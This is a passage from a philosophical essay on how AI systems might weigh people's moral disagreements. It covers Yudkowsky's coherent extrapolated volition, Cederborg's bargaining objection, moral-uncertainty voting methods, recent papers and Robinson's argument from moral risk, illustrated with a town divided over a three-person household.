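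A moral conviction therefore enters CEV in two ways. During extrapolation, it is a claim that facts and arguments can correct and that might persuade other people. If it survives, it becomes a wish, which counts for more if its holders feel strongly and if many others share it. Counting the wish doesn't require assuming that satisfying it would make anyone better off, but it also doesn't involve checking whether the conviction is true.

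### When extrapolated wishes agree

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Where people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, the system should generally leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so an AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

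If extrapolation left the town divided about marriage, the household would be safe for the same reason that pineapple is. But Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something specific than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. This could help the neighbours, who might need little support because they want to prevent only one narrow kind of future, in which three people live as a married household. The household could answer that it also wants to prevent something specific, which is being broken up. Somebody would have to decide which side is asking for interference before the rule could settle their dispute.

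Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules in the same paper. He came to see them as suitable for a world people might choose to live in, but was wary of building them into the first system because they might make later improvements too hard to agree on. He meant CEV as an initial process that could replace itself with whatever people would prefer.

He also suggested a reason to expect extrapolated wishes to cohere. The wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. Hatreds can cancel out this way when two groups of similar strength hate each other, but that doesn't help Williams's minority of 100, who may hate nobody while a million people want them gone. Their safety depends on the million losing their hatred during extrapolation.

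Yudkowsky admitted that this might not happen. He imagined that 80 per cent of people remain selfish after extrapolation. They approve a rule allowing anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, because the rule does the voters themselves no harm. When a questioner said this felt wrong, Yudkowsky replied that she was relying on an inalienable right that the majority in the example didn't recognise. He said that if he wrote such rights into the system himself, he would be taking over the world, and he guessed that at least three of his first ten would be mistaken. He expected the system's successor to include a bill of rights, and suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the result before it took effect and be able to switch the system off.

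Arbital adds a fallback. The system also extrapolates the project's contributors as a separate group, which can accept or reject the result of extrapolating humanity as a whole. If they reject it, the system tries again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated thinking that would, given unchecked power, ignore other people's volitions and welfare. This would remove the torturers but, like Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, would probably keep the neighbours who sincerely think the three would live better apart.

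### An AI that does what is right

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers giving the AI a different goal, which he calls moral rightness. The AI would use its intelligence to work out what is morally right, and do it. According to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of the relevant chapter, the AI would fall back on CEV or shut itself down if it couldn't find suitable moral truths.

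Nobody has a seat in this design. If all 997 other residents object to the household, their objection matters only as evidence, which the AI can reject if it has better evidence. The AI would also need the enforcement premise before breaking up the household.

An AI that does what is right may be terrible for us. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's example. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the only right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die.

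Bostrom also discusses a weaker goal, moral permissibility, under which the AI does what humanity's CEV would prefer among the morally permissible actions. People could then decide many things that morality doesn't settle. No majority could have the household broken up if that were impermissible, but if it were permissible, the result would depend on people's extrapolated wishes. The weaker goal still doesn't prevent hedonium, because on the theory in Bostrom's example, any action that produces less than the greatest possible balance of pleasure is impermissible.

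Bostrom therefore says he is inclined to set aside one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and other animals, and leave the other hundred billion for pleasure. He admits that this means not always putting morality first, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström disagrees, because the decision affects only the Milky Way. It might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, and the pleasure in other galaxies no more excuses this than the survival of seven billion people excuses a murder. He shares Bostrom's preference for sparing the Milky Way, but doubts that doing so counts as taking morality seriously.

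If hedonistic utilitarianism is certainly true, Häggström is right. A morally uncertain AI could have a moral reason for the preserve, since even a fairly small party in a moral parliament could bargain for one galaxy in a hundred billion. But Bostrom's example assumes that the AI has already found the answer. A designer who would refuse to act on that answer wants the AI to treat people's convictions as evidence, but also wants to give people some say in what happens to them.

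### The fanatics' lottery ticket

Arbital proposes to settle disagreements between extrapolated people with Bostrom's moral parliament, but with seats for people instead of theories. A minority can then use its influence on whatever matters most to it. Vegans, for example, wouldn't need to seize control of the system to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals and could agree to protect them.

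Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found that the same rules can help people who want others harmed. He assumes that extrapolation works perfectly and that a delegate faithfully represents each person. In his scenario, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. The delegates all bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

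Suppose the fanatics are 1 per cent of the population. The heretics' preferred outcome is worth 10 to each of them, and the maximum punishment is worth −1,000. Without a deal, the lottery is worth (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × −1,000) = −0.1 to each heretic. The heretics would therefore accept any deal worth more than −0.1, including one worth 0, in which they gave up everything they hoped for. The fanatics would accept a lesser punishment if they preferred having it for certain to a 1 per cent chance of the maximum.

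If the maximum punishment is worse, the heretics will accept a worse deal:

| Value of the maximum punishment to a heretic | Value of the lottery to a heretic |
|---|---|
| −100 | 8.9 |
| −1,000 | −0.1 |
| −10,000 | −90.1 |
| −1,000,000 | −9,990.1 |

A superintelligence could devise extremely bad punishments, so even the lesser punishment could be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then tortures those minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates will agree even to this if the AI can think of something far worse.

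The lottery never takes place. Once the delegates have made their deal, almost all of them vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins outright. The heretics are then certain to suffer that punishment, even though the risk the deal was meant to avoid did not exist.

The fanatics gain leverage without cheating or bluffing, in the same way as the 20 delegates who won better conditions for pigs. Removing the lottery would take leverage away from both groups. Cederborg adds that without the lottery, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

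In 2023 Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note added to the Arbital page. He wrote that if hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the 1 per cent who want to create hell for everyone else can "steal the entire future". The heretics' −1,000 and 10 have the same ratio. He agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a lottery over who becomes dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't smart enough to implement CEV, though he thought it was probably a bad idea for unenhanced humans to try in any case.

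### A say over preferences about yourself

Cederborg traces the problem to a person's lack of control over which preferences about them the AI adopts. The person in his example, Steve, has negligible influence over this because he is one among billions. Cederborg proposes that the AI should take a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule would protect everyone else. The fanatics could no longer threaten the heretics with the maximum punishment, because the AI would ignore their wish for it.

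A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015) had earlier considered counting a person's concern about someone else only if it had the same sign as the other person's concern for themselves. Your wish that I not suffer would count because I don't want to suffer either, but your wish that I burn in hell would not.

Cederborg's rule excludes some nosy preferences and works well against cruelty, but it gives the household of three less protection. It would discount the wishes of neighbours who find the arrangement revolting, but not of those who believe the three would live better apart, because they are concerned for the three's well-being. It would also count the prude's wish to save the lewd from corruption. An inquisitor's wish to burn a heretic to save his soul would count too, unless extrapolation first convinced the inquisitor that burning wouldn't save it.

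Removing the exception for well-being would let Steve decide alone, but it would also remove a protection for infants. Yudkowsky asked in 2004 what would happen to them if a system relied purely on individual volitions. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so a system that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn it into something its parents would not recognise. Under Cederborg's rule, the parents' wish that their child grow up counts because they are concerned for its well-being. The same exception gives well-meaning neighbours a say. A designer could apply it only to people who can't judge for themselves, but she would then have to decide who they are.

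Deciding which preferences are "about Steve" is just as difficult. If Steve eats pork, a vegan's wish that he stop may be a preference about Steve or about the pig. If it is about Steve, he can probably have it ignored by withholding his approval. The pig can't do the same, because the rule gives that power only to people whose volitions the system extrapolates. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret similarly objects that under CEV, other animals and possible digital minds count only as far as extrapolated humans care about them. Moret compares this to extrapolating only men and hoping that they would care enough about women. Arbital's reply is that extrapolated animals might want terrible things, and that humans can still choose to protect animals.

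Yudkowsky's other reason for starting with a collective system was that it could later give individuals control, while a system built around individual control could never change its own ground rules. This assumes that the collective would use its power well enough to reach the better arrangement. Cederborg's fanatics show how its first decision could instead be a catastrophe, which may be as hard to undo as any rule about individual control.

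In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that the lack of control affects every AI that does what a group wants, however the group reaches its decisions. A commenter replied that developers are unlikely to give the first very capable AIs such a goal, because it is easier to make an AI that follows instructions. Arbital also describes CEV as far too hard for a first attempt. These points make Cederborg's objection less urgent, but anyone who wants to build such a system later will still have to answer it.

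### Giving the seats to theories

In a parliament of theories, the fanatics' creed gets seats in proportion to the system's credence in it, not to the 1 per cent of the population who hold it. That credence might be one in a million if the creed rests on claims about God that the evidence doesn't support. If 60 per cent of people held the creed, it would gain seats only to the extent that their agreement was evidence for it. Someone who simply hates people, without believing they deserve to suffer, would get no seats, because he isn't making a moral claim.

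At a credence of one in a million, a punishment worth −1,000 reduces the value of the lottery from 10 to only about 9.999, so the other delegates would concede almost nothing to avoid it. But a severe enough punishment would make the lottery worth less than 0. With a credence of p in the creed, this happens when the punishment is worth less than −10(1 − p)/p, which is −990 when p is 0.01 and about −10 million when p is one in a million. If the AI could devise a punishment worth −1 billion, the lottery would be worth about −990 even at a credence of one in a million, and the other delegates would again concede a great deal to avoid it.

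Evidence can reduce this leverage, but while the baseline is a lottery and the punishments have no limit, only a credence of exactly zero in the creed would remove it. No evidence could then make the system reconsider. That is hard to defend for a system that is supposed to learn from moral testimony, even if the creed seems not worth considering.

A different baseline would help more. If nobody were punished when the delegates failed to agree, the creed's delegates would have nothing to threaten. But if there were also no law on meat in that case, the pigs' delegates would lose most of their leverage too. A baseline that leaves things as they are also favours whoever is already doing well, including any slave owners.

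The designer therefore has to distinguish a threat to harm people from a demand to stop harming someone. She could rule out punishment as a baseline while allowing a ban on meat, but a farmer who would lose his living may see the ban as a punishment. To answer him, she has to say what people are entitled to before the bargaining starts, which is the same problem as deciding who gets a say in what happens in the household.

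### What extrapolation does to a conviction

Suppose 200 of the town's 700 objectors would still object after extrapolation. A system that treats convictions as evidence might give those 200 no power over the household, but their objections could still be better evidence than the original 700.

There is a good case that it is. More knowledge would remove the false factual beliefs that Dworkin excluded. More time to think would expose contradictions, and self-knowledge would show the man who hates green shoes that he is bitter. The system can make all these corrections without first determining whether the household is doing wrong.

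Better thinking also plausibly improves moral judgement more generally. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung sets out the view that smarter people should be better at moral reasoning, other things being equal. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, since many of those scientists were Jewish or lived in countries at war with Germany. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* argues that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and observes that the ethics of scientists and mathematicians have been "all over the map".

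Becoming "more the people we wished we were" is a different kind of change, because it moves people toward their own ideals. Fred wants to hate less, so it would remove his hatred. But a fanatic who is ashamed of pitying heretics and wishes he were stricter would lose his pity, and become more consistent and more dangerous. The change therefore improves people's testimony only if their ideals are better than their impulses, as Yudkowsky hopes they usually are.

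People who grew up together during extrapolation would no longer judge independently, just as Devlin's jurors did not, and their verdicts would all depend on the same procedure. Suppose the system starts with a credence of 0.5 that the household does wrong. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in the procedure would make everyone condemn the household whether or not it does wrong, and that otherwise the procedure leads everyone to the right answer. If all eight billion people then condemn the household, the odds that it does wrong are only 20 to 1.

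Arbital compares agreeing on CEV to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to find out. Yudkowsky similarly imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers who might accept extrapolation because they expect it to lead everyone to Islam, while he accepts it expecting something quite different. The comparison with scientists explains why opponents might agree on a procedure. But an electron has a mass that experiments can get wrong, and it isn't clear what an extrapolated conviction would measure.

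Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* holds that people who ask what is right are asking what their own extrapolated judgement would be. On this theory, an objector's extrapolated conviction settles what is right in the objector's sense of the word, rather than being evidence about some further moral fact. It is evidence for the household only to the extent that the three would reach the same conclusion after extrapolation. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper is more cautious about what anyone should learn from the result. He says that CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it, though he allows that it might disagree with him for reasons he hadn't thought of.

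If the three would come to agree with the neighbours, the system could give them the facts and arguments that would persuade them and let them decide whether to separate. If they would disagree even after learning everything the neighbours know, extrapolation has removed the mistakes the system could have corrected, and the two groups still want different things for the same house.

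## AI systems designed to be uncertain about morality

Nobody knows how to build the system Yudkowsky described, but researchers have built far simpler ones that weigh several moral theories at once. Their designers have to decide where each theory's weight comes from. That choice determines whether people's moral judgements are used as evidence, as preferences, or as preferences that are called something else.

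In an early proposal of this kind from 2017, quoted by Robinson, Bogosian argues that designers should respond to moral disagreement by making machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality". The machine operates on the assumption that there is a correct moral theory, but it is uncertain which one, and it gives some weight to the judgements of each theory. Disagreement counts as evidence in this design because it gives the machine a reason to doubt any single theory.

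### Agents trained on trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents to act while uncertain about which moral theory is right. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate score from each moral theory. They put the agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which saving several people means harming someone else. Many rule-based theories treat causing a harm as worse than failing to prevent it, while utilitarian theories often treat the two as equally bad.

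Philosophers usually compare whole outcomes, but these agents act one small step at a time. The agent therefore has to score each step under each theory, assuming that all the theories together will determine the later steps. Under a utilitarian theory, walking to the switch might be worthwhile if the agent will then pull it, but pointless if the other theories will prevent that.

The agents used two voting methods. In Nash voting, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the program multiplies those votes by the credence in the theory. The program learns a voting strategy for each theory, as if the theories were players in a game. Variance voting involves no strategy, because the program equalises how widely the theories' scores vary and then calculates expected choiceworthiness.

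Nash voting has two flaws. A theory gains no influence when more is at stake for it, and an option that is no theory's favourite can't win, however good a compromise it is. The law on factory-farmed meat shows the second flaw. Suppose again that the credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.2. If it is wrong, a ban is worth 80, welfare standards 50 and having no law 0. If it is harmless, they are worth −30, −3 and 0. If each theory spends its whole budget on its favourite, having no law wins by 0.8 to 0.2. Under variance voting, the ban scores −0.90, the standards 0.51 and having no law 0.39, so the standards win.

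In the experiments, uncertainty helped curb the extreme behaviour that commitment to one theory can produce. But Nash voting often failed to settle into a stable pattern. Variance voting was more easily upset by irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option could change which of the existing ones won. Kenneth Arrow proved that some such defect is unavoidable, since no voting system without chance or a dictator can both respect unanimity and ignore irrelevant alternatives.

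The agents learned how to act on their credences but learned nothing about morality. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that a designer sets the credences in advance, from her own beliefs or a survey of the people affected, and they leave it to future research to let agents revise them. If a survey finds that 60 per cent of people are utilitarians and the designer enters 0.6, she is giving those people 60 per cent of the votes rather than estimating how likely utilitarianism is to be true.

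The relabelling is plainer in *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021). The paper sorts people in a society into a few classes by their moral preferences, then uses those classes in a method for deciding under moral uncertainty. A machine built this way for the town might assign 0.7 to condemning the household of three and 0.3 to accepting it. It would appear uncertain even if all 1,000 residents were sure of their views, because its numbers measure how people differ. The 0.7 therefore gives the machine no reason to think the household is probably doing wrong, though the method may be a fair way to share influence.

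### Credences that depend on the situation

Researchers often collect moral judgements by showing people simulated dilemmas, which may differ from real situations. The paper *Accounting for Context* (June 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car in a tunnel. In the simulation, the car must either hit three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and probably kill its passenger, and people judge that it should swerve. In the real tunnel, the car could also slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. People's judgement about the simulation is therefore weaker evidence about what the car should do in the real tunnel.

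The paper therefore lets the credence in a moral theory depend on the action being evaluated. Its main example is a robot choosing between two rooms in a fire. The left room contains insulin, which could save many people if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains one person. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the view that actions are right or wrong according to rules. It lacks the computing power to forecast well whether the blockade will continue, so its utilitarian assessment of the left room is unreliable.

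For that room, one method multiplies the utilitarian credence of 0.6 by the reliability factor of 0.1 and leaves the other credence at 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, the resulting 0.06 and 0.4 become about 0.13 and 0.87. A more cautious method sets the utilitarian credence to the lower of its starting value and the reliability factor, which gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. For the right room, where the consequences are easy to predict, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

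This is a sensible way to treat a witness. A neighbour may be a good judge of whether a child is going hungry but a poor judge of whether three people should be allowed to marry each other, so a system should not give all her opinions the same weight.

But the method can overrule a unanimous judgement. In a variant, the robot considers two forms of utilitarianism. The first requires it to calculate the consequences of every action. The second requires it to follow a rule to save lives wherever possible, and to calculate only when no rule applies. The robot has too little computing power to trust any of its calculations, but it can still trust the rule, which covers only the right room.

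| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the robot should always calculate | 1 | 0 |
| Value if it should follow rules where it can | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credences in the two theories | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Score | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the room on the left higher, but the robot goes to the one on the right. This choice violates the weak Pareto principle, the same principle that conflicts with individual liberty in the case of the prude and the lewd.

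*Accounting for Context* defends this result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within the parts of a group reverses in the whole. Its example is the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in most of the largest departments, because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. But the comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the departmental figures were the better guide to whether Berkeley treated women unfairly. That suggests trusting the two theories where they agree and distrusting the total.

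If the robot used the same pair of credences for both rooms, the left room would score exactly one point higher, whatever those credences were. The robot prefers the right room only because it scores that room mainly by the theory that gives higher numbers. There might be a good reason to go right, since a dependable rule favours saving the person there, while the case for the insulin rests on unreliable forecasts. But that would justify lowering the left room's score, which the method doesn't do. Both theories' assessments of that room are equally unreliable, so the rescaling cancels the discount and leaves the credences at 0.6 and 0.4.

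The paper also proves that suitable reliability factors can turn any starting credences into any others, short of 0 and 1. Whoever chooses the factors can therefore make one action beat another whenever the first action's score under at least one theory is higher than the second's score under the same theory or a different one. The paper does not present either of its two methods as the way people adjust their credences or the way they ought to.

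In the tunnel example, the system treats human judgements as evidence and assesses how far to trust them. By contrast, in the paper's closing example, an AI assistant is helping a woman called Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote, and she favours Malaga after comparing their carbon footprints. The assistant reminds her that she has preferred good-value hotels in the past, which the paper treats as a deontological argument for Lanzarote. Sally answers that sustainability matters more on this trip because she will hardly be in the hotel. The paper describes her as having a higher moral credence in the consequentialist preference. Her concern about carbon may well be a moral conviction, but wanting a good-value hotel is an ordinary personal preference rather than a view about right and wrong, even though the paper calls it deontological.

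### When people change their answers

A system can only take people's judgements into account if it knows what they are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and their record of violent crime. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in varying order so that people would not recognise them.

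On average, people changed their answer to the same pair of patients between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often for pairs with more trade-offs. This limits how reliable their answers can be as evidence about right and wrong. If someone chooses one patient in 80 per cent of her answers and the other in 20 per cent, and there is a right choice, at most 80 per cent of her answers are correct. A system could ask her many times and take her usual answer, but this would remove only the random variation, and her usual answer may still be wrong.

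The researchers also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. One kind of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent ways of deciding both shifted than for people who were stable in both. Predictions for some of the unstable group also got worse over time.

Over the sessions, many participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. A system should prefer their earlier answers if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices alone fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. They note that their participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, and that opinions might change more over longer periods.

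They call the answers moral preferences and ask which ones an AI should follow. Yet sorting changes in the answers into legitimate and arbitrary ones requires treating each answer as evidence of the person's considered view. That shows what she values, but a system needs a further step to treat it as evidence about who ought to get the kidney. A man might decide after long thought that heavy drinkers should always go last, and give that answer in every session. The system would then have strong evidence of his view but would still need to determine whether it was correct.

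### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to approach moral questions with the humility they would bring to open empirical ones, and to spread their confidence over different views instead of adopting a fixed framework. This is close to treating moral objections as evidence about right and wrong, though the constitution gives no credences and no formula for combining them.

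Anthropic also wants Claude to behave conventionally by default. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. This treats human agreement as evidence about the model's reliability. The same instruction would have been risky in 1957 if it had covered opinions about homosexuality, but Anthropic's examples are norms such as those against murder and torture, on which people agree far more widely than on marriage. On divisive political and social questions, Claude should generally give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion.

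The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, take a similar approach to contested subjects. By default, a model should describe the significant views fairly, give them attention in proportion to their acceptance and support, and avoid pushing its own opinion. OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, which the model should plainly call wrong. Attention in proportion to support might reflect how likely each view is to be right, or it might give each group of people its share of attention, and a model can follow the rule without knowing which.

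These instructions suit an assistant that mostly talks. If a resident asks whether three people may live as a married household, the assistant can explain both sides. If he asks for help with a petition to evict them, it has to help or refuse, and a balanced summary won't settle which. Schuster and Kilov regard moral disagreement as a core unsolved problem for AI safety. They found that written principles give controversial outputs neither enough epistemic justification nor enough political legitimacy. Reticence leaves a company with fewer controversial outputs to defend, but the company still has to justify the rest. It could try to show that its principles are probably correct, or that the people affected had a fair part in choosing those principles.

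### Robinson's argument from moral risk

Those two justifications correspond to treating disagreement as evidence and treating it as something to settle by compromise. Robinson considers several reasons for choosing one over the other and finds none decisive.

The need for public acceptance seems to be a reason to design AI systems that compromise between people's moral views. "The Moral Machine experiment", a study of how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, argued that even if ethicists agreed, their agreement would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to buy the cars. But Robinson points out that no voting method guarantees that the losers will accept the result. A system that treats people's judgements as evidence could also give everyone an equal say, and the public might accept it just as readily.

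But a system that counts everybody equally to keep them content no longer takes account of how reliable each person is. So a designer may have to choose between accuracy and acceptance after all, at least when people know how much their opinions count.

Safety also doesn't settle whether an AI system should treat moral objections as evidence or as preferences. A system that followed total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being, might fill the world with as many people as it could hold. Putting the decision to a vote would probably prevent this, but so would having the system spread its credence over everyone's moral views. A badly chosen voting rule could be catastrophic, as could a mistake about how to weigh moral evidence.

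Robinson shows that treating moral objections as evidence and treating them as preferences can agree in practice, even though the evidence approach might seem better at getting close to the truth. Someone who thinks food should be both healthy and delicious will choose meals that are good on both counts. Someone who thinks only one of these matters, but doesn't know which, will tend to choose the same meals to be safe. An observer who saw only the meals could not tell whether the person was balancing two values or was unsure which one was real.

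She then imagines people who disagree about a rule requiring seat belts. Some think the rule is morally required because it would save lives, and others find it repugnant because it restricts freedom. The system may become unsure whether the rule is right, yet remain certain that voting is the morally right way to handle such disagreements.

People may also disagree about whether to vote on the question. The system could treat that second disagreement as evidence, work out its credences in the various ways of deciding, and conclude that a vote is best. The vote on seat belts might then produce a compromise, such as a small fine for not wearing one. Here the system uses evidence to decide that it should compromise, but people could instead vote to let it weigh the evidence. However many levels there are, the system must start with some method that it doesn't first justify by another.

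Robinson concludes that designers should start with whatever carries the least moral risk, which combines the chance of getting things morally wrong with how bad the mistake would be. Her example of extreme risk is someone who destroys the world believing this is either the best thing he could do, because it ends all suffering, or the worst, because it ends all happiness. An option that every plausible moral theory permits carries very little risk.

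Whether a system that compromises between people's moral views is riskier than one that builds a coherent position depends on the quality of the information each uses. A system that learned people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and compromised between them could be much riskier than one that built a coherent position from the arguments of moral philosophers. If the first system had better information, or the second had worse, the second could be riskier.

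This advice is useful but not neutral, because people's moral views affect which risks they see. A confident preference utilitarian sees little risk in building a system that satisfies preferences, and Robinson grants that an appeal to uncertainty may not persuade such a person. In the town, someone who thinks the household is harmless will see wrongful eviction as the main risk, while someone who thinks it is gravely wrong will worry more about leaving it alone. They might still agree that the system should prefer mistakes it can correct later, which would usually favour letting the three stay.

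### Whether a superintelligence would need to ask

Robinson's system ignores Alice's belief that the cinema is open once it knows that the cinema is closed. A superintelligence might one day be in the same position on moral questions. If it already knew every reason behind the neighbours' objection, the objection itself would give it no further evidence about whether the household does wrong.

A system with better judgement than people could still learn from their objections. Suppose it has studied the question and puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the three do nothing wrong. If a neighbour who is right six times in ten objected, and her judgement rested on something the system had missed, the odds would fall to 66 to 1. Twelve such neighbours, judging independently, would reverse the odds to about 1.3 to 1 that the three do wrong. But if the system had already weighed everything that led the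 neighbours to their view, the odds would stay at 99 to 1 no matter how many neighbours objected.

People's testimony would then have no influence on the system, and the household would be in no better position than its critics. The household would be safe only while the system judged it innocent. If the system concluded that the three were doing wrong and that interference was justified, it could evict them without learning anything from their protests. It might not even hear the protests, since it could predict them. Robinson notes that people might object that a system that predicts the result of a fair process without carrying it out lacks the right basis for its decisions.

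One reply is that people may perceive moral facts that a machine can't. Robinson mentions the view that humans have better access to moral truth, while an AI must rely on the evidence they provide. A woman who has nursed a dying parent may recognise that a doctor's remark was cruel before she can explain why. If her judgement draws on what that experience was like, her stated reasons leave out some of her evidence.

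This gives a system a good reason to keep listening, especially early on, but that reason may not last. A superintelligence could study which remarks wound people and why, and perhaps model her experience closely enough to predict her judgement in new cases. It might also have experiences of its own. And being unable to explain a judgement doesn't show that the judgement is perceptive, since many people who condemned homosexuality couldn't explain theirs either.

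The argument also gives most weight to people with the relevant experience. In the town, these are the three themselves, along with former members of such households and people who grew up in one. Most of the 700 objectors have never lived that way, so if moral perception depends on experience, their testimony would count for less than that of the people they want to stop.

Another reply is that people are entitled to a say for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A surgeon may know that an operation is best for her patient and still need his consent. His right to refuse doesn't depend on how well either of them judges surgery. Similarly, a superintelligence could be certain about the ethics of marriage and still owe the three control over their home. It would also owe the neighbours an answer to their arguments, if Sagoff is right that respecting people means responding to their ideas.

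This reply holds however much the system learns, so it is the stronger of the two. But it doesn't determine who gets a say in what. The three can claim the right to control their own home, and the neighbours can claim a vote on their town's laws. The household's claim looks much more like a patient's right to consent, which covers his own body, than the neighbours' claim does.

A designer must also decide whether evidence can change the system's belief that people have a right to a say. If it can, a sufficiently confident system could conclude that they have no such right. If she fixes the belief in advance, as in the seat-belt case where the system is certain about voting, she relies on a moral judgement that no later testimony can correct. That risk seems reasonable to take to protect people's control over their own lives, because if a system wrongly took that control away, nobody might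 be able to restore it.

### If there is nothing to be evidence of

An error theorist, who thinks that no moral claim is true, would say that the 700 objections are evidence only about the 700.

A system that took this possibility seriously would learn less from agreement. In the earlier example, ten independent objectors who were each right six times in ten raised the system's credence that the household did wrong from 0.5 to about 0.98. Suppose the system instead starts with a credence of 0.5 that there is no moral truth about the matter, 0.25 that the household does wrong, and 0.25 that it doesn't. Suppose also that if there is no truth, each resident is as likely to condemn the household as to accept it. Ten objections then raise the credence that the household does wrong to only about 0.75. They also lower the credence that there is no truth from 0.5 to 0.24, because independent residents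 are more likely to agree if there is a moral truth. If the residents had a shared upbringing, that could also explain their agreement, and the system would have much less reason to believe in moral truths.

People who disagree about marriage often disagree about whether there are moral facts. Robinson considers an argument that this favours compromise, because a system shouldn't presuppose anything that people contest, and only the evidential approach presupposes moral facts. She answers that people also contest how to handle disagreement, so a system that avoided every contested assumption could never decide anything.

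She is equally unconvinced by the opposite argument, that a system may as well assume there are moral facts because nothing matters if there aren't. Someone who doubts morality may still think it rational to pursue their own interests. And if the system evicted the three because it assumed a moral truth that didn't exist, they would still have lost their home.

Other anti-realists deny only that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. They can still be uncertain about morality and learn from argument. On one such account, a morally unsure person is trying to find out what she would value after ideal reflection, with full information and as much time and advice as she wanted. Testimony can help her. If most people who started with intuitions like hers have come to accept households of three after careful thought, she has some reason to expect that she would too.

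This preserves part of the evidential treatment, and it resembles CEV carried out by one person for herself. But her reflection may not lead to a single result, because small differences in which arguments she chooses to hear first, whom she trusts and when she stops might lead her to different values. Two gardeners can agree that a garden should flourish, even though one means that it should produce vegetables and the other that it should attract butterflies. Studying gardens further won't show that either has misunderstood the word "flourish". Likewise, people who agree that they should care about everyone impartially may find several defensible ways to interpret that principle.

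If so, a credence of 0.3 in a theory of liberty could mean two things. There might be a settled view that she would reach on reflection, with a 30 per cent chance that it favours liberty. Or there might be no settled view, and she would come to favour liberty in three out of ten attempts at reflection. In the first case, the system should keep collecting arguments and testimony. In the second, there is nothing more to discover about her values, and at some point she has to commit to a view or accept that the question has no answer for her.

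An anti-realist committed to a moral view needn't give it up when someone who has reflected just as well disagrees. She should check whether the disagreement exposes a mistake by her own standards. If it doesn't, she can keep living by her view and still have good reasons to compromise with people who live by another. Such a neighbour might believe for the rest of her life that marriage is between two people, and still vote to leave the household alone.
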